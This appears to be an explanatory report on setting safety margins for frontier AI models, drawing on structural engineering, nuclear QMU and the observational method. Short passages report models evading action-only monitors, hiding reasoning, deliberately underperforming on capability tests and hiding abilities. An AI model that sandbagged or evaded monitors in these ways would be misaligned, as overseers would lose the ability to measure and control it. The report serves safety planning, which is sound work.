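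Assuming a constant rate of growth may also be too optimistic. METR guesses that AI is causing perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and more capable models could speed up research further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in response to METR's estimate. They now think that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company will probably do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Forecasts like this are speculative, but a developer can allow for acceleration without accepting them. If growth starts at 9x a year and its speed doubles steadily over the next twelve months, the fourfold increase takes 6.3 months and the sixfold one 7.8, which leaves 1.5 months to respond instead of 2.2.

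Users can also get more out of a model by spending more on running it, without new training. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a computer system in 5% of attempts. Someone who pays for 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success, and can easily tell which attempt worked. A developer that tests with a single attempt would record 5%. As computing gets cheaper, more people can afford 20 attempts, so the elicitation gap for an existing model grows while its effective compute stays the same.

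### When tests and monitors fall behind

Cybersecurity tests show how little warning a developer may get. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended range. About eight months later, in December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had broken into its hardest range in every run they completed.

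The test was easier than attacking a real network would be. Nobody was defending the range, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. But the success rate jumped from 0% for the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 100% for the later ones. A developer using this range as an alarm still could not have set a threshold that a model would cross before it had the full ability. Measuring how far into the network each model got would give earlier warning.

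Once every new model passes a test, the developer also can't tell how far past the test's level the models are until somebody builds a harder one. If that takes longer than the models take to improve, the developer has no measured margin and must rely on forecasts or assume the worst.

Better models also make predictors less accurate. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down and, when asked, can better control what their written reasoning reveals. In simulations, they also got past a monitor more often than older models did when it could see only their actions. A monitor calibrated on last year's models may therefore miss more than its stated rate, even if the monitor and its threshold haven't changed.

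Each miss can also do more harm when the model is more capable. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of harmful actions when the developer calibrates it, and that by the next calibration the rate has doubled to 2% and the average miss does five times as much damage. If the number of attempts stays the same, the expected harm is ten times higher. To bring it back to the original level, the developer would need a miss rate of 0.2%. The developer should therefore start from the errors measured on today's models, but choose M and its monitors' thresholds for the models it expects to have just before the next calibration.

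### Compute or calendar time?

Raw computing power is the easiest unit to count, but the worst one available for a margin. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for 9x progress overall. If two years' worth of progress (81x) happened in one year while computing power still only tripled, efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, and a developer that counted only hardware would think the year was normal.

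Effective compute includes those gains, but developers have to infer it from how well models perform. In 2023, Anthropic suggested one proxy, a model's error in predicting unseen text, which tends to fall smoothly as models grow. A particular dangerous skill may not develop as smoothly. If success at some task rises from 5% to 60% within a single fourfold step, the developer needs an alarm based on simpler skills that appear earlier. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it hoped dangerous abilities would follow smooth trends, but that each new generation of models had brought unexpected abilities.

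Time horizons are easier to picture than effective compute, but equal ratios don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a developer set a limit of 30 minutes and an alarm at 10, the margin would nominally be threefold, but a small improvement in capability could use it up. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time, so a ratio makes more sense for the longer tasks that matter today. Developers should still check this as testers add longer tasks.

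Calendar time has two practical advantages. Outsiders can check whether a company tested its models within six months, but they can't check its estimate of effective compute. Time also covers improvements that nobody knows how to measure, which is why Anthropic counted post-training progress in months. The disadvantage is that the amount of progress in a month varies. Six months of growth is a factor of 3 at 9x a year, 5.9 at 35x, and 9 at 81x.

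A developer needs to measure the margin in both capability and time, because danger depends on capability while safeguards take time to build. It can express the buffer as a ratio of capability and the response time in months, then use the latest growth rate to convert between them. Testing at whichever trigger comes first, capability or time, as Anthropic and DeepMind originally planned, protects against both sudden jumps in capability and the gradual buildup of small improvements.

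The current version of Anthropic's policy relies more on a schedule, with a risk report every three to six months, according to GovAI. At 9x a year, capability grows by a factor of 1.7 to 3 between reports, and at 81x by a factor of 3 to 9. If progress is now twice as fast, a company that used to report every six months would have to report every three to keep the growth between reports the same, and build its safeguards in half the time.

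## How could an AI developer calibrate margins in practice?

An AI developer can copy the structure of load and resistance factor design (LRFD), in which engineers give each source of uncertainty its own factor and set that factor from data. Structural engineers could also estimate failure probabilities, because they knew what counted as failure, their loads did not react to the design, and they had decades of buildings that people were content with. AI developers can't yet make such estimates, though they have some of these advantages and could develop more.

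### What carries over from structural engineering

| What structural engineers had | What AI developers have |
|---|---|
| A defined limit, such as the force that permanently bends a beam | Fairly clear limits for filters, where people can label outputs, but capability limits that keep changing |
| Loads that do not adapt | Ordinary users, but also attackers who look for gaps and training that favours the predictor's mistakes |
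| Beams they could break in a laboratory | Models they can attack as often as they like, but no safe way to test a catastrophe |
| Decades of satisfactory designs | A few years of very different models, and a record they could start keeping now |

A safety factor means little without a fixed limit to measure it from, and the limits for AI are changing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that capability thresholds will keep changing as society adapts to AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes an Anthropic policy that lists some abilities whose thresholds and safeguards "are not clear at present". If a developer leaves a factor of 10 and danger turns out to begin at half the level the developer assumed, the real factor is 5. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on thresholds while designing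 the tests, and testing both at the critical level and within a set margin of it. Agreeing on thresholds this early at least makes it harder for a company to move them after seeing the results.

Structural engineers have begun to calibrate learned predictors too, so the fact that a predictor is learned isn't an obstacle in itself. De, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Gaussian Process–Extreme Gradient Boosting Machine Learning Framework*, did this for thin domes under external pressure. Small dents make such domes buckle well below the load that theory predicts. In 582 experiments, the actual buckling load ranged from 10% to 109% of the theoretical one and averaged 56%. Traditional rules assume something close to the worst result. De and colleagues instead trained models to predict a dome's strength from its shape, material and quality of manufacture, and used the predictions to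 design domes for a target β.

They also checked whether the models' error estimates were right. A neural network and a support vector model were almost equally accurate, with typical errors of 0.075 and 0.082. Each also gave ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time. The neural network's ranges contained it 97.8% of the time, and the support vector model's only 38.4%. If the errors follow a normal curve, the standard deviation of the support vector model's errors was about 3.9 times what its ranges implied. An engineer who trusted those ranges and left a margin of three standard deviations would face a 22% chance of failure instead of the expected 1 in 740.

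An AI developer could run the same check on a cost model or a harm classifier, using labelled examples from outside the training data. The developer would have to repeat the check whenever training or attackers changed the outputs.

Even a factor with a long record may need revision. *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas* (Slobbe, Rózsás and Yang, 2022) recalculated a partial factor in the European rules for shear in concrete and found that the current value was about 20% too low.

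Researchers brought safety factors into machine learning about a decade ago. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, proposed "safety reserves" for models that face uncertain conditions. Let θ stand for a condition the model might meet, R(h, θ) for the average loss of model h under that condition, and R*(θ) for the loss of the best possible model. The developer limits or minimises the worst value, over all θ, of either

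R(h, θ) / R*(θ) or R(h, θ) − R*(θ)

The choice between a ratio and a difference can change which weakness the developer works on. Suppose a diagnostic model is wrong for 3% of adults and 14% of children, and the best possible error rates are 1% for adults and 10% for children. The ratios are 3 for adults and 1.4 for children, but the differences are 2 and 4 percentage points. A developer who minimises the worst ratio will work on adults, while one who minimises the worst difference will work on children.

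Varshney thinks such reserves matter most where mistakes do serious harm and data are scarce, as in medicine. A streaming service that chooses video quality can just minimise its average error. The reserves protect only against conditions the developer has thought to include, and they don't determine how large a ratio is acceptable.

### A partial-factor procedure

A developer could combine partial factors with the record-keeping and triggers in METR's sample policy. The procedure below is based on these sources, but it is not an established method and has not been tested.

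The developer first writes down the capability limit and the permitted failure rate of its safeguards. It then gives each source of error a separate factor, with its own evidence and expiry date.

| Factor | Evidence for its size | When it expires |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor error | How far past results were from later, better measurements | When the developer changes the tests or retrains the predictor |
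| Elicitation gap | How much more a better-funded team gets out of the same model | When new tools or prompting methods spread |
| Growth | The latest growth rate, applied to the time until the next assessment and response | At the next assessment, or earlier if growth speeds up |
| Weakened safeguards | How much the miss rate rises as people attack the safeguards | When somebody finds a new kind of bypass, or after a set period |

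The model has to pass two checks:

measured capability × growth × elicitation × predictor error ≤ capability limit

measured miss rate × weakening × predictor error ≤ permitted miss rate

Both checks include a factor for predictor error, because capability tests and harm classifiers each make mistakes, though the two factors will differ in size. Only the check on the miss rate includes a factor for safeguards weakening.

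To set the factors, the developer needs a record of every prediction and its outcome. If the next model resembles the earlier ones, the ranking argument behind conformal prediction applies, and a factor equal to the worst of ten past errors will be too small about 1 time in 11. Reducing that chance to 1% would take 99 past assessments, so companies would probably have to pool their records.

The next model may also be too different from the earlier ones. US weapons scientists have an archive of about 1,000 nuclear tests, but according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of QMU Methodology*, the new weapons they could certify from it would be nearly identical to tested designs. METR's sample policy similarly lets a developer skip parts of an assessment for a slightly modified model if the reasons for considering the original safe clearly still apply.

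A crude record can be more accurate than a detailed analysis. NASA once put the chance of a fatal Space Shuttle crash at 1 in 100,000, but the actual rate was between 1% and 2%. Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005), in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, point out that the record of earlier space launches might have suggested a rate as high as 10%. That estimate would have been 5 to 10 times too high, while NASA's was 1,000 to 2,000 times too low.

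They suggest judging nuclear experts in the same way. From informal conversations, they estimate that about 24 of nearly 1,200 American nuclear tests, or 2%, gave results that confounded the people who planned them. AI companies could publish the equivalent figure for their own assessments.

Some events should prompt a new assessment before the factors expire. METR's sample policy suggests reassessing after each doubling of effective compute, before a model starts to run significant operations inside the company, and when new patterns of use appear or the system's architecture changes. The policy recommends automated benchmarks to catch unexpected jumps in performance. A developer should also recalibrate whenever an error exceeds what its factor allowed for.

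### An example with three factors

Suppose a developer expects capability to grow fourfold before it can next assess the model and respond. It thinks skilled outsiders could get up to three times as much out of the model as its own testers, and that its measurements could be too low by a factor of 1.5. Together, these factors give a safety margin of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18, so if danger begins at 900 units of effective compute, the developer has to act at 50.

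Multiplying assumes that elicitation and measurement go badly wrong at the same time. If the two errors are independent, the developer can combine their logarithms as a root sum of squares:

√((ln 3)² + (ln 1.5)²) = √(1.21 + 0.16) = 1.17

Since e^1.17 is about 3.2, the total is 4 × 3.2, or about 13. The developer can wait until about 70 units. Growth stays outside the square root because the developer expects it, so it can't cancel out another error.

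The smaller figure makes sense if each factor covers the same number of standard deviations of an error that is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale. It is unsafe if the errors share a cause. For example, a model that deliberately underperforms makes the measurement too low and also defeats attempts to draw out its full ability. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the combined factor rises to about 15, and if they are perfectly correlated, it is 18 again.

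If outsiders usually get twice as much out of a model as the developer does, and occasionally three times as much, the developer has to multiply by the full factor of 2, as with growth. Only the remaining factor of 1.5 is combined with the measurement error under the square root, which gives a total of about 14.

If the errors have heavy tails, even 18 may be too small. Eardley and colleagues also explain that the ordinary formulas for combining errors work only when the result changes smoothly with each input. These formulas fail near a "cliff", where a small change in an input makes a large difference to the result. A model that suddenly becomes able to complete a whole cyberattack might be at such a point.

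When in doubt, the developer should use 18. At growth of 9x a year, using 18 instead of 13 delays progress by less than two months, which is much less harmful than passing the limit.

Keeping the factors separate also helps the developer see where to improve. Either perfect measurement or reducing the elicitation factor from 3 to 2 would lower the total from 18 to 12. Halving the growth factor, by testing and responding sooner, would lower the total to 9. If the errors are independent, perfect measurement helps much less, lowering the total only from 13 to 12.

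The developer needs to calculate margins for its safeguards separately. Suppose it allows its filter to miss 1% of harmful requests, expects the miss rate to double before the next calibration, and thinks its labels could understate misses by a factor of 1.5. It then has to calibrate the filter to a miss rate of 1% / (2 × 1.5), or about 0.33%. To establish with 95% confidence that the filter meets this rate using 999 harmful examples, the filter must catch every one.

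### Comparing margin with uncertainty

After the United States stopped testing its nuclear weapons in the early 1990s, weapons scientists developed *quantification of margins and uncertainties* (QMU) as another way to judge margins. QMU compares the distance to failure, M, with the uncertainty about that distance, U. The scientists apply it to each stage at which a weapon could fail, using old test results, laboratory experiments, simulations and expert judgement.

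Eardley and colleagues explain the ratio of margin (M) to uncertainty (U) with a petrol engine. The fuel ignites if the spark has enough energy, and extra energy makes almost no difference. Suppose ignition takes 20 units of energy, the spark normally has 50, and U is 10. The margin is 30, so M/U is 3. If the spark's energy follows a normal distribution with standard deviation U, the spark will be too weak about 1 time in 740. If it follows a Lorentzian distribution, which has very long tails, and half of all sparks fall within 10 units of 50, the spark will be too weak about 10% of the time. Reducing that to 1 in 740 would require an M/U of about 235.

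The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* explains that U must include uncertainty about the limit as well as about the system. The earlier total of 18 leaves out uncertainty about the limit. If danger might begin at 600 units instead of 900, the developer needs another factor of 1.5, which brings the total to 27.

Weapons designers find M/U most useful for tracking one system over time. They can calculate how the ratio falls as the gas in a weapon ages, and replace the gas bottle before the ratio gets too low. An AI developer could set expiry dates in the same way. In the example with a factor of 18, it would use logarithms, so M starts at ln 18 and U is ln(3 × 1.5). The ratio is 1.9 on the day of the assessment and falls to 1.0 after 7.6 months of growth at 9x a year. The weapons laboratories want a ratio well above 1. If the developer wanted to stay above 1.25, it would have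 to reassess within about five and a half months.

A single ratio can hide whether uncertainty comes from individual faults or shared ones. The National Academies describe one imaginary group of weapons in which 10% are faulty, and another in which there is a 10% chance that all of them are faulty. Using two weapons instead of one raises the chance that at least one works from 90% to 99% in the first group, but leaves it at 90% in the second. Copies of an AI model share their faults because they have the same weights, so a second copy of a harm classifier will miss the same harms as the first.

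### Monitoring with prepared responses

Civil engineers often have too little data about the ground they build on, because soil can vary over short distances. *What is the observational method?*, from Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers, describes two common ways of dealing with this. Engineers can use a high safety factor, which the American engineer Ralph Peck considered wasteful, or rely on experience with similar ground, which he considered dangerous. Peck recommended a third approach, the *observational method*, in which engineers monitor the ground and the structure during construction and change the design if necessary. At London's Tottenham Court Road station, the ground moved less than engineers had predicted, so they left out one level of supports and saved four weeks and £715,000.

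The method depends on planning for conditions worse than expected. In *Past and Future of Applied Soil Mechanics*, Peck complained that some engineers designed for average conditions without a plan for worse ones. Most of these designs held up anyway, and the engineers got credit for saving money. In the full method, engineers calculate in advance what their instruments should show under the most likely conditions and the worst conceivable ones, and they prepare a response to every significant deviation they can foresee.

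*The Observational Method*, by O'Brien, Liew and colleagues, explains that the distance between the trigger and the limit typically depends on how long a response takes. An AI developer could apply this to successful bypasses of its safeguards. Suppose it can tolerate 100 bypasses a week, the weekly number doubles every two weeks, and retraining the filter takes four weeks. It has to start retraining when bypasses reach 25 a week. If it keeps a stricter filter ready and can switch to it within a day, it can wait until they reach about 95 a week.

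Schweckendiek and Korff, in *2nd generation of Eurocode 7*, describe how to set the trigger from a target failure rate. Engineers estimate the probability of failure at each instrument reading and act at the reading where that probability reaches the target. This connects the observational method to reliability calibration, but AI developers mostly lack the failure probabilities they would need to apply it.

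Engineers can also start with a cautious design and relax it as evidence comes in. Anthropic did something similar when it launched Fable 5 with a very wide biology filter and narrowed it later. METR's sample policy suggests giving a new model to a few vetted users first and expanding access gradually. This works when the company runs the model on its own servers. But a company can't take back published weights, and ICE warns that the observational method is useless when engineers can't change the design.

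Some failures also give no warning. Peck describes two grain elevators close together on almost identical soil. One began to lean, and its movement doubled about every five years until it exceeded a foot and the owners added supports, in time to save it. The other hardly moved and seemed more stable, but it collapsed completely within a day or two. A few slanted timber piles had been holding it in place under great stress, and when some of them broke, the rest of the foundation couldn't take the load. Peck admits that he would probably have recommended measuring its movement and doing nothing unless it accelerated, and that the elevator would have collapsed anyway.

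The new European rules treat the observational method as equal to partial factors, but they forbid it where monitoring can't detect the start of a failure. The same restriction would rule it out for some of the most serious AI risks. A filter might stop every attack until somebody finds a bypass that works on everything, and if a model hides an ability, its developer's measurements won't show that ability growing. Peck thought an analysis of the second elevator's foundation would have revealed the danger, even though measurements would not. The AI equivalent of that analysis would be to understand what happens inside the model, which developers can do only in part.

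### Objections and alternatives

A margin may not protect against a failure nobody has thought of, such as the swaying of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, and a large capability margin does nothing about a risk the tests don't measure. The National Academies list "unknown unknowns" among the unsolved problems of QMU. Eardley and colleagues wanted the weapons laboratories to set up a formal process for finding every way a weapon could fail, and METR's sample policy sets aside time for open-ended testing. These efforts can reduce the number of unknown failures, but nobody can tell how many remain. Monitoring helps with failures that develop slowly, because an engineer can notice that a building is leaning without knowing why.

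The numbers can also create false confidence. When the National Academies reviewed QMU, the laboratories had no common rule on whether U meant one standard deviation or two. If errors are normally distributed, a ratio of 3 could therefore mean a failure rate of 1 in 740 or 1 in a billion. AI companies could also choose their factors to get the answer they want. A 20% reduction in any one of the three factors in the example might look reasonable, but reducing all three by 20% cuts the total from 18 to about 9.

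This is a good reason to publish the factors separately, with the evidence for each, so that outsiders can replace the ones they doubt. Eardley and colleagues distinguish the reliability scientists calculate from the confidence a president needs, which they say "is not a number like M/U". A company could likewise use the factors to decide when to act without claiming they prove a model is safe.

Other critics would rather make safety depend less on the AI. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, distinguish a safe AI from one that people use safely. They imagine a factory that already has a reliable controller and an independent shutdown system. The owner lets an AI run the process, and a monitor returns control to the old controller if the process moves outside set bounds. The AI can even keep learning, because the shutdown system doesn't depend on it.

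Where this is possible, it is probably better than relying on a margin for the AI's own errors, but it still requires a margin. If the factory has no independent shutdown system, the monitor has to return control before the process becomes unsafe, and somebody must decide how early. Engineers can do this well for physical systems. For example, they can calculate that a car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 64 metres to stop, then check this on a test track. For a chatbot, the monitor is usually another learned model, which needs a margin of its own.

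Bloomfield and Rushby would add further layers, with simpler systems guarding any guard that itself uses AI. They also want systems that can recover from failures, but they accept that recovery cannot undo irreversible harm. Adding layers can make each layer's margin less critical, provided the layers fail for different reasons.

A system can also fail safely by passing uncertain cases to a person, as Varshney describes. Varshney warns that the distance between a model's score and the threshold, which developers often treat as a measure of certainty, is "fairly meaningless" for inputs unlike the training data. For rare combinations of features, Varshney recommends always asking a person. This could catch a request in an unfamiliar cipher that a harm classifier scores as harmless, which no practical margin on the score would catch. But if 0.1% of a billion daily requests looked unusual, people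 would have to review a million a day.

Removing the hazard would be better still. METR's sample policy suggests filtering dangerous chemistry and biology out of the training data so that the model never learns them. A developer would still have to test whether the model can work out the missing knowledge or find it with a search tool. Explaining a model's decisions afterwards is a weaker protection because, as *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) points out, the explanation is not the rule the model uses.

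A mathematical proof of safety could in principle replace a margin. In 2025, Winther and Fredriksen wrote that formally verifying large neural networks was not practical, and Bloomfield and Rushby called proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative. Even with better proof methods, a developer would need an exact definition of what must not happen. Engineers can write one for a car that must stay a certain distance from the car in front. For a chatbot that must not help anyone build a weapon, the developer would probably have to use a learned predictor of harm as the definition, and the proof would be only as reliable as that predictor.
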